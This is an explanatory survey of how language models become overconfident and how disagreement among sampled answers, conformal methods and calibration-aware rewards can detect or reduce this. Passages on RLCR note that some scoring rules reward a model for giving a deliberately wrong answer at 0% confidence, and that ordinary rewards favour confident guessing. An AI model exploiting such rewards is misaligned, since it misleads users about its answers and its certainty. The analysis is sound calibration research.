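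Larger models predict text better, so one might expect the problem to fade as models grow. Cao, Valiant and Liang first studied a simplified setting in which a few items are very common and most are rare, as words are. In a power law, the item at rank $r$ has a frequency proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. With $n$ training examples, the share of future items that the model has never seen shrinks roughly as

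$$n^{-(1 - 1/\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, a thousand times as much data reduces the unseen share by a factor of about 32. If $\alpha$ is 1.1, the same increase reduces it by less than half. Calibration improves just as slowly when $\alpha$ is near 1, because much of the probability belongs to rare items that the model has little data about.

They then measured the gap in real language models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For ordinary text, the exponent was again close to zero, so larger models accumulated errors at about the same rate as smaller ones. This may explain why developers still restrict sampling from large models about as heavily as from small ones.

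Base models had too much entropy, while the largest instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, had too little. Whether to increase or reduce the spread therefore depends on how the model was trained. Lowering the temperature would bring a base model closer to balance but worsen the imbalance in a large instruction-tuned model.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Samplers usually remove odd tokens before the draw. Each one may have a tiny probability, but a vocabulary can contain a hundred thousand of them, so their probabilities add up. If removing some of them reduces the chance of drawing an odd token from 0.5% to 0.1% at each step, the chance that a 500-token text contains at least one falls from 92% to 39%.

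Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Min-p sampling instead removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction, such as 0.1, of the most likely token's probability.

Top-p and min-p differ most when the model is unsure. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 and another thousand have 0.0007 each. To reach a total of 0.9, top-p has to keep more than 850 of the thousand, and the model then picks one of them two times out of three. Min-p sets its minimum at 0.03 and removes them all. This is clearly better if the thousand tokens are nonsense, but if they are possible names for a character in a story, every story will use the same name.

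Neither method distinguishes true answers from false ones. In the 1904 example, top-p at 0.9 leaves only St Louis and Chicago. If the original probabilities were correct across many such questions, sampling after the cut would be right 50% of the time, compared with 46% without the cut and 60% for always giving the top answer. Chicago, the most likely mistake, is sampled slightly more often after the cut because it receives part of Paris's probability.

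The cut also affects confidence. The share of samples with the answer St Louis rises from 60% to 67%, although the chance that St Louis is right is still 60%. An agreement score that was well calibrated without the cut is now seven points too high. Studies that report agreement therefore need to state these settings as well as the temperature.

The recall test gives some indirect evidence on whether a stricter top-p cut would reduce factual errors. In their main runs, Pan and colleagues set top-p to 0.95 and limited sampling to 20 candidate tokens for the Qwen models, with a limit of 64 for Gemma. GPT-OSS-120B ran with no top-p cut. Each of the four models failed about as often at T = 0 as at T = 1, so sampling does not seem to have caused many of the errors, even in GPT-OSS-120B. A stricter cut would therefore probably prevent few errors on questions like these. It could matter more in long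 replies, or at temperatures above 1.6, where the forecasting model began to produce unreadable answers.

Cutting tokens also raises the log loss used to measure entropy calibration. If a person writes a word that the sampler has removed, the truncated model gives that word a probability of zero, and the log loss becomes infinite. Cao, Valiant and Liang prove that a model could reduce its entropy without increasing log loss if it could reliably predict how uncertain the text would become after each possible next token. It could then avoid tokens that make the later text more uncertain and keep those that are merely rare. Their proof assumes such a predictor and does not provide one.

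## Experiments that compare several sampled answers

Software can ask a model the same question several times, compare the answers and act on any disagreement before replying to the reader. Differences between the answers are then useful even if they all sound equally certain. Depending on the method, the reader gets the most common answer, a confidence score or "I don't know".

### Majority voting

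Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, has four steps:

1. Sample several complete replies to the same question, each with its own reasoning.
2. Take the final answer from each reply and ignore the reasoning.
3. Count how often each answer occurs.
4. Return the most common one. Its share of the samples can serve as a confidence score.

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced the method in 2022, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, so one mistake can make the answer wrong. A mathematics problem usually has several routes to the right answer, while different mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers, so the right answer has an advantage in a vote. Voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 18 percentage points over greedy decoding in the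 largest model they tested.

Voting over many samples selects the answer that the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If the correct answer is St Louis, but a model answers Chicago in 60% of its runs and St Louis in 40%, a single sample is right 40% of the time, while a vote over many samples is almost always wrong.

### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters. Whole sentences rarely match word for word, so Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed grouping them by meaning first, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Suppose a model gives these ten replies to the question about the 1904 Olympics:

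| Reply | Times given | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "St Louis" | 4 | St Louis |
| "The Games took place in St Louis, Missouri" | 2 | St Louis |
| "Chicago" | 3 | Chicago |
| "Paris" | 1 | Paris |

A second model puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The software then computes the entropy over the groups, which is again 0.90 for shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Without grouping, the entropy of the four wordings would be 1.28, and the model would look less certain only because it phrased one answer in two ways.

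Farquhar and colleagues brought the method to a wide audience in 2024 with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. Averaged across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. They aimed the method at one kind of error, which they call confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines confabulation as answering without enough knowledge, so that repeated samples are arbitrary or contradict each other. If a model has learned a false fact and repeats it every time, its semantic entropy is zero.

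### Abstaining when samples disagree

The simplest use of disagreement needs only two samples. If they agree, the software returns the answer, and otherwise it returns "I don't know".

Suppose we sample two answers to each question from a model. On half of the questions, it gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. On the other half, it gives each of five answers with probability 0.2. The model is calibrated, so an answer with probability 0.9 is right 90% of the time. On the first kind of question, the two samples agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% and are both right with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%, so they agree on a wrong answer 9% of the time.

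| Questions | Procedure | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | One sample | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| | Two samples must agree | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| Five answers at 0.2 | One sample | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| | Two samples must agree | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| **All questions** | **One sample** | **51%** | **49%** | **0%** |
| | **Two samples must agree** | **38.5%** | **12.5%** | **49%** |

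The check removes about three quarters of the errors and a quarter of the right answers. Of the answers that remain, 75% are right, up from 51%. Most of the improvement comes from declining to answer hard questions. When two samples agree on a hard question, the answer is right only 20% of the time, the same as for a single sample.

Reading the probabilities directly would work better than comparing two samples, which takes little compute but gives only a noisy estimate of them. A system that gave the top answer on the easy half and declined the hard half would be right on 45% of all questions and wrong on 5%. Voting never declines, so with many samples it would be right on 55% of the questions and wrong on 45%, only four points better than a single sample.

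Now suppose that on a fifth of all questions the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and that the other four fifths are divided as before. In the last row, ten samples must agree instead of two.

| Procedure | Right | Wrong, varying answers | Wrong, same answer every time | No answer | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 41% | 39% | 20% | 0% | 41% |
| Two samples must agree | 31% | 10% | 20% | 39% | 51% |
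| Ten samples must agree | 13% | 1% | 20% | 66% | 37% |

The check doesn't catch repeated errors. The samples always agree on them, so they have an agreement score of 100% and count as confident errors at any cut-off. A stricter check can even make the answers that pass less reliable. Requiring ten samples to agree removes nearly all of the other errors, but it also removes most of the right answers, while every repeated error still passes.

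### Two samples on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues ran the two-sample check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the four models from their overconfidence test. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. The same model then received the question and both answers, and judged whether the answers were consistent. The software returned the first answer if they were and "I don't know" if they were not. GPT-4.1 graded the results. The single-sample figures are averages over the same two answers used in the check, which makes the comparison more precise.

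The models first received the questions with no mention of scoring. The score with no penalty is the share of right answers, and the drop in score when each error loses one point is the share of wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 with no penalty and 0.43 with the penalty, so it was wrong on 28% of the questions. Rounding can shift the shares of wrong answers by about one percentage point.

| Model | Procedure | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right among answers given |
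|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | One sample | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |
| | Two samples and check | 61% | 9% | 30% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | One sample | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% |
| | Two samples and check | 42% | 14% | 44% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | One sample | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| | Two samples and check | 36% | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One sample | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% |
| | Two samples and check | 34% | 20% | 46% | 63% |

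The check removed about two thirds of the first three models' errors, but only a third of Claude's. Claude declined a third of the questions even without the check, so it had probably already withheld many of the answers on which its samples would have disagreed.

The check was much better than chance at dropping wrong answers. With it, GPT-5 was right on 42% of the questions and wrong on 14%. If GPT-5 had dropped the same number of answers at random, it would have been right on about 30% and wrong on 26%. But the check also dropped some right answers from every model, which is why Kalai and colleagues see ordinary accuracy scores as an obstacle to adopting such checks.

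They scored the models at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error, which correspond to thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. If the question does not mention the penalty, the answers are the same at every penalty, so the scores at 3 and 9 can be approximated from the shares of right and wrong answers. Each cell gives the score for one sample, then the score with the check.

| Model, penalty not stated | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
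|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | −0.1 → 0.3 | −1.8 → −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | −0.8 → 0.0 | −3.5 → −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | −0.9 → −0.1 | −3.7 → −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | −0.5 → −0.3 | −2.3 → −1.5 |

The check lowers every score when errors carry no penalty and raises every score at the other three penalties. It starts to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score once the penalty for an error exceeds about half a point, and GPT-5's once it exceeds about a quarter of a point. But at a threshold of 0.9, where an error loses nine points, two matching answers are not enough evidence, and all four models would still score higher by declining every question.

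### Telling the models the penalty

In the second part of the experiment, the prompt stated the scoring rule. At a threshold of 0, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so the check would have made no sense. Instead, each model picked the better of its two answers.

| Model, penalty stated | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
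| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The second sample now improved every score, and did so at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 as well. Supplementary figures from Kalai and colleagues show that, with one exception, the models also abstained more often as the stated threshold rose.

At a threshold of 0, the improvement is only one or two points. This is the experiment's closest test of how repeated sampling affects accuracy in recent models. Choosing between two answers differs from voting, but both methods can only return an answer the model has given, and on obscure facts the samples often don't include the right one.

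At a threshold of 0.5, an instruction telling Grok 4 about the penalty raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22, and the check without the instruction raised it to 0.21. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.14 with either change alone. The check helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro more than the instruction did, and all four models scored highest with both. The instruction adds one short passage to the prompt and needs no second sample, while the check requires two more calls to the model.

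### What a comparison at equal cost might show

A single sample takes one call, while the check takes three calls, two to generate the answers and one to compare them. Kalai and colleagues did not give the single-sample condition extra computation to compensate. They used default settings throughout and say the experiment is not a controlled comparison between models.

We therefore don't know whether comparing two samples is the best use of three calls. The model could instead reason for longer before giving a single answer, or review one answer twice. A third sample might also help more than a call that judges the first two. Because the judging call includes the question, some of the benefit may come from reading the question again, not from the disagreement between the samples. An experiment could test this by having the model judge a single answer and abstain as often as it does when comparing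 two.

The experiment cost $2,778.56, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, the instructions that accompany the code. Grok 4 cost the most at $949.52, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at $826.18, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost only $154.40. The high total reflects the long reasoning that models do before answering. Claude may have reasoned much less under its default settings, which would be another reason not to read the results as a ranking. (The instructions also list GPT-5.2 where the article has GPT-5, so it is not certain which version produced those results.)

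GPT-5 was still wrong on 14% of the questions after the check, and the results do not show how many of these errors were stable. In some cases the model may have been unsure and happened to make the same guess twice, as in 12.5% of the cases in the worked example. In others it would give the same wrong answer every time. More samples would separate the two groups, but the check would still miss the stable errors.

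### Comparing different models

Asking a different model can catch a stable error, because the second model may not share it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes such a method. The lead author and several co-authors work at MIT or its joint laboratory with IBM.

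The method measures how similar two answers are in meaning, with a score $s$ that is 1 for identical meanings. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two samples from the model under test, and $q$ a sample from one of the other models. The method then computes three averages over samples:

$$\text{own disagreement} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r, r')]$$

$$\text{total uncertainty} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r, q)]$$

$$\text{extra disagreement between models} = \text{total uncertainty} - \text{own disagreement}$$

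Suppose a model always answers Chicago to the question about the 1904 Games. Of four other models, two always answer St Louis, one Chicago and one Paris. If $s$ is 1 when two answers name the same city and 0 otherwise, the model's disagreement with itself is 0, so self-consistency does not detect the error. Only one of the four other models agrees with it, so the total uncertainty is 0.75. If the model had answered St Louis and three of the four had agreed, the total would be 0.25.

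Hamidieh and colleagues call the first quantity aleatoric uncertainty and the third epistemic uncertainty. In the first section, aleatoric uncertainty came from the question, but by their definition it is also high when a model's answers vary because it lacks knowledge.

The next experiment used ten tasks and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Unlike the SimpleQA experiment, it used the same number of samples for both methods, with ten from one model for self-consistency and two from each of five models for the new score. On average, the new score separated right from wrong answers better on every task. AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and by 0.13 on translation from German. With Mistral 7B as the model under test, the new score's average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best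 of the other methods, which included semantic entropy.

The advantage of comparing answers across models is largest when a model's own samples agree closely. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and picked the 5% of cases in which those samples agreed most. Even there, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than right ones did. Some earlier methods save money by consulting a second model only when the first one's samples disagree to some extent, so they would miss these errors.

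The effect on what a user sees is smaller. The table shows accuracy on the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty, averaged over the five models. It also shows the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. This area is roughly the average error rate as a system goes from answering only the questions it is most certain about to answering all of them.

| Task | Accuracy, own samples | Accuracy, five models | Area, own samples | Area, five models |
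|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 69.2% | 0.304 | 0.206 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 69.0% | 70.2% | 0.254 | 0.208 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 96.5% | 97.8% | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 54.8% | 54.2% | 0.391 | 0.335 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 0.220 | 0.195 |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, accuracy at this level of coverage was slightly lower with five models, even though the area improved. The new score must therefore have helped mainly when the system answered fewer questions. A system that declines only one question in five would gain little or nothing from it on these two tasks.

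The method works best when a question has one right answer that models phrase in similar ways. Two good summaries of a news article can differ a lot, so disagreement between them is weak evidence of an error. The method also relies on models making different mistakes. If the models have learned the same false claim from similar training data, they will agree on it, and the score will be low despite the error. For this reason, Hamidieh and colleagues chose models from different companies over slightly altered copies of one model.

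A second model also adds knowledge. In a separate test that paired Mistral 7B with one other model, the method helped even when the other model was less than half Mistral's size, but on TriviaQA it helped more when the other model was larger and more capable. If the second model is clearly better, it might make sense for a user to take its answer instead of using it as a check.

### How well agreement works on larger models

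Hamidieh and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SimpleQA, the test Kalai and colleagues used. The two-sample check either keeps or drops an answer, so we can estimate its AUROC from the shares of right and wrong answers it dropped.

| Model | Score | AUROC on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Own samples | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | With other models | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Own samples | 0.53 |
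| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | With other models | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two-sample check | about 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | Two-sample check | about 0.77 |
| Grok 4 | Two-sample check | about 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two-sample check | about 0.63 |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement between its own samples predicted correctness barely better than a coin toss, and adding other models helped only a little. For the newer models, agreement between two samples was a fairly useful signal. The newer models' answers may vary more when they lack the relevant knowledge, but the method of comparing answers could also explain the gap. Many SimpleQA questions ask for a date or a name. A general text-similarity measure can rate two different dates as very similar, while a language model that reads both will detect the conflict. Running both comparisons on the same answers would show how much the method matters.

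### Asking the same question in different words

The wording of a question may cause a model to give the same wrong answer every time. Rephrasing the question can then produce a different answer without a second model. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. One rephrasing of "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" is "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"

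They divided a fixed total number of samples among different numbers of wordings. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5.

| Samples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 samples of one wording | 0.756 | 0.602 |
| 1 sample of each of 6 wordings | 0.803 | 0.620 |
| 12 samples of one wording | 0.801 | 0.611 |
| 2 samples of each of 6 wordings | 0.820 | 0.633 |

Six samples spread over six wordings were about as informative as twelve samples of one wording, though producing the rephrasings also takes some computation. Rephrasing did not lower accuracy. When Cox and colleagues raised the sampling temperature instead, discrimination improved but accuracy fell. They measured only discrimination, although they describe these gains as better calibration.

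The benefit of using several wordings depended on the model's training. Cox and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which had further training on human preferences. They used their own uncertainty score, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning. On TriviaQA, going from one wording to six raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. The base model's samples were more informative to begin with, and its AUROC rose only from 0.875 to 0.881.

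The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording. With two wordings and six samples of each, differences between wordings accounted for 38% of the variation in its answers, compared with 34% for the base model. The figure would be about 17% for a model unaffected by wording. This fits the idea that post-training narrows a model's answers to each prompt without making it more certain of the underlying fact, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

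GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are several generations old, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Rephrasing the question also cannot reveal an error that the model makes with every wording. If it has learned the wrong successor to Balfour, it will probably name the same person each time.

### The number of samples

The studies used very different numbers of samples for each question:

| Method | Answers sampled | Other work |
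|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 2022 | 40 | Counting |
| Semantic entropy, 2024 | 10 | Up to 45 pairs to compare |
| Two-sample check | 2 | 1 judging call |
| Disagreement between five models | 10, two from each | Similarity scores |
| Rephrased questions | 6 or 12 | Writing the rephrasings |

The first few samples usually provide most of the information. In tests by Cox and colleagues, going from six to twelve samples for one wording of the question raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.045 on TriviaQA and by 0.009 on Natural Questions. Samples do not depend on each other, so a company can generate them at the same time, and users need not wait ten times as long for ten answers. The computation still costs about ten times as much, which is a serious expense for models that reason at length. If a system abstains whenever two samples disagree, it can save some of that computation by stopping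 at the first disagreement.

### Conformal answer sets

The methods so far give a score or a decision, without any promise about the error rate. Conformal prediction, a general statistical technique, turns the same samples into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. Collect $n$ questions with known answers and sample the model repeatedly on each.
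2. Score each question as 1 minus the share of samples that give the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and find the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose own score, 1 minus its share of the samples, is at most $\hat q$.

The set then contains the right answer with at least 90% probability, even if the model is badly calibrated. This guarantee requires the new question to come from the same source as the labelled ones, so that any order of the questions would have been equally likely. It therefore does not apply to medical questions if the labelled ones are trivia. The guarantee is also an average over questions and does not apply to each question or topic separately.

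In the worked example without the repeated errors, if there are enough samples for the shares to match the probabilities, the right answer has a share of 0.9 on 45% of the questions, 0.2 on 50% and 0.1 on 5%. With 99 labelled questions, position 90 falls among those with a share of 0.2, so $\hat q$ is 0.8 and the set contains every answer with a share of at least 0.2. The set has one answer on the easy questions and five on the hard ones. The sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, and the reader can tell from their size how uncertain the model is.

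If the model repeats the same wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, the right answer never appears among the samples for those questions, so its score is 1. Position 90 now falls in this group, so $\hat q$ is also 1, and the set would have to contain every possible answer, including ones the model never gave. Such a set satisfies the guarantee but is useless. A target of 75% can be met with the same one-answer and five-answer sets as before, but on the repeated errors the set contains a single wrong answer and looks just like the set for an easy question.

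The same technique can set the cut-off for abstaining. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, 2024), which Kalai and colleagues cite, chooses how much agreement to require so that the expected rate of wrong answers stays below a limit. In the example with repeated errors, those errors have the highest agreement, so any cut-off leaves wrong answers on at least 20% of all questions unless the system declines every question.

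## Training experiments on spread and calibration

Training experiments can help to identify the causes of overconfidence, because they change one part of the training and compare the results.

For several years, researchers have studied how post-training affects calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether a proposed answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. The GPT-4 report (2023) documented the drop in calibration after reinforcement learning that Kalai and colleagues cite.

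*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that several later studies confirmed that well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning, and that another found that training for reasoning often makes models worse at abstaining. But Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human preferences. Post-training can therefore affect these two measures of confidence differently.

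### How rewarding right answers concentrates probability

Many current reasoning models learn through RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. An automatic check gives each solution 1 point if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is positive for right solutions and negative for wrong ones.
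4. An update makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely.

This can reduce spread even among right solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem by three routes with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the third gives a wrong answer. The average reward $\bar r$ is 0.9. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the expected update changes the score of each route in proportion to

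$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the route's probability and $r_i$ its reward. With a step size of 5, one update has this effect:

| Route | Result | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.66 |
| B | right | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.29 |
| C | wrong | 0.10 | −0.45 | 0.05 |

Route B loses probability even though it always gives the right answer, because the model uses route A twice as often, so A receives twice as much reward and is reinforced more strongly. Entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.78, and only part of this fall comes from removing errors.

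In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. They trained one copy only on tokens from right solutions and another only on tokens from wrong ones. The table shows entropy per token, average accuracy on five mathematics tests, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

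| Training | Entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Right solutions only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Wrong solutions only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| GRPO with a higher cap on increases | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| GRPO with entropy kept near its original level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |

Learning from correct solutions reduced entropy the most, and learning only from incorrect ones increased it. This sharp fall in entropy during RLVR is called entropy collapse.

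The cap in the fifth row limits how far a single round of training can raise a token's probability. At the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to about 0.60, but a rare token at 0.010 can rise only to about 0.012. Raising the limit to 28% lets rare tokens gain more, and in this experiment that prevented the collapse. Less varied training problems made the collapse worse.

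All the trained models have an average accuracy between 42% and 46%, although their entropy differs by a factor of about 60. The last column varies a little more. Training only on right solutions more than doubled average accuracy, but the model still solved about as many problems in 64 attempts as before. It seems mainly to have become more consistent at finding solutions that were already within its reach. (Two of the five tests have only 30 problems each, so a difference of two or three points in this column means little.)

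Entropy was also a poor guide to performance during training. Jin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy. A value of 1 means the two rank in the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed. On four of the five mathematics tests, the correlation was between −0.15 and 0.09. On a programming test it was −0.89, so accuracy tended to be higher when entropy was lower. On an instruction-following test it was 0.63 for the Qwen model but −0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Keeping entropy high is therefore not a reliable way to make a model more accurate.

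### Entropy bonuses and overconfidence

Developers can counter the collapse by adding a term $\alpha H$ to the training objective, where $H$ is the model's entropy. A positive $\alpha$ rewards spread and a negative one penalizes it. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four values of $\alpha$. Overconfidence was worst at −0.001 and became milder with each increase, to 0 (ordinary training), 0.001 and 0.002.

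The researchers compared the average log probability per token in right and wrong solutions. Before training, right solutions generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. Ordinary GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them. The same thing happened in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so this effect is not limited to one model. However, they tested the ordering of penalties and bonuses only on Qwen.

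The measure is also indirect. Average accuracy more than doubled during training, so a calibrated model's confidence should have risen too. A smaller gap between right and wrong solutions doesn't prove that discrimination got worse either. Suppose right solutions have an average token probability of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.80, and training raises these to 0.95 and 0.89. The gap in log probability shrinks by nearly half, but the right solutions may still rank above the wrong ones as often as before. Jin and colleagues do not report ECE or AUROC, which would settle both points. Their results suggest that an entropy bonus protects calibration, but don't show by how much, or whether the model's stated confidence would also improve.

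### Lowering entropy on purpose

Some researchers deliberately caused entropy collapse to improve reasoning, while others were trying to prevent it. Shivam Agarwal and colleagues published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* in 2025. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) describes that paper as the first to study this idea in the post-training of language models, but with only a limited analysis of why the method works.

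Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained models without an answer key. The reward was the negative of the model's average entropy per token, so greater certainty alone increased it. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions, and accuracy rose on every test.

Sharpening can raise accuracy while worsening calibration, without adding any knowledge. In the 1904 Olympics example, training that moves all the probability to St Louis raises accuracy from 46% to 60%. But it also raises the model's confidence to 100%, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.40 and the Brier score worsens from 0.22 to 0.40.

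Prabhudesai and colleagues show that confidence and accuracy rose together during training, and take this as support for using confidence as a reward. Both also rise in the example, confidence from 46% to 100% and accuracy from 46% to 60%, but the gap between them grows from 0 to 40 percentage points. Judging calibration requires comparing confidence with accuracy, and the paper's main results are accuracy figures.

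They also ran several controls. They rewarded correct formatting to check whether the model only learned to present its answers properly, and gave random rewards to check whether any training would help. Another method rewards the majority answer among the samples. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Reward | AIME | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.0% | 76.2% | 90.6% |
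| Random | 15.6% | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| Correct format | 15.6% | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Majority answer | 17.2% | 82.2% | 93.3% |
| Low entropy | 27.0% | 82.3% | 91.1% |

The gain on AIME is large, but the model was trained on the same 30 problems it was tested on, though without seeing the solutions. Only GSM8K had separate training and test questions. There, the entropy reward did better than the format reward for three of the six models and slightly worse for the other three. The only large difference was for Mistral 7B, which scored 49.2% with the entropy reward and 39.3% with the format reward. The method may help a model adapt to a particular set of problems more than it improves reasoning in general.

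Rewarding certainty can also reinforce errors, as majority voting does when a model's most common answer is wrong. Jin and colleagues provide some direct evidence that it can make models overconfident, since their entropy penalty produced the most overconfident model. That model was also rewarded for right answers, so training on low entropy alone could have a stronger effect.

### A reward for honest confidence

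Ordinary RLVR gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that guessing with high confidence costs something. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then writes a confidence figure $r$. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

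$$R = y - (r - y)^2$$

The first term rewards being correct, and the second subtracts the Brier penalty. If the answer's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

$$q^2 - (r - q)^2$$

For any answer, the best confidence to report is $r = q$. The expected reward is then $q^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The table shows why bluffing earns a lower expected reward in the 1904 example.

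| Reply | Correctness alone | Brier penalty alone | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "St Louis, 60%" | 0.60 | −0.24 | **0.36** |
| "St Louis, 95%" | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| "Chicago, 30%" | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| A city the model knows is wrong, "0%" | 0 | **0** | 0 |

A reward for correctness alone does not depend on the model's stated confidence. The Brier penalty alone makes a deliberately wrong answer the highest-scoring reply. Only the combined reward favours giving the best answer with an honest confidence figure.

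This theorem describes the best possible behaviour and does not guarantee that training will reach it. It also depends on the scoring rule's penalties being bounded. If the log score replaces the Brier penalty, an honest "St Louis, 60%" scores −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. A deliberately wrong answer would then score higher on average than an honest one whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

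The reward does not encourage the model to vary its answers. The best policy is to answer St Louis every time and write "60%", so RLCR is meant to make the model report its uncertainty honestly without any spread in its answers.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally comes with two paragraphs that contain the necessary facts and several that do not. The researchers removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In the third row of the table, a second model, trained on labelled answers, estimates the confidence.

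| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
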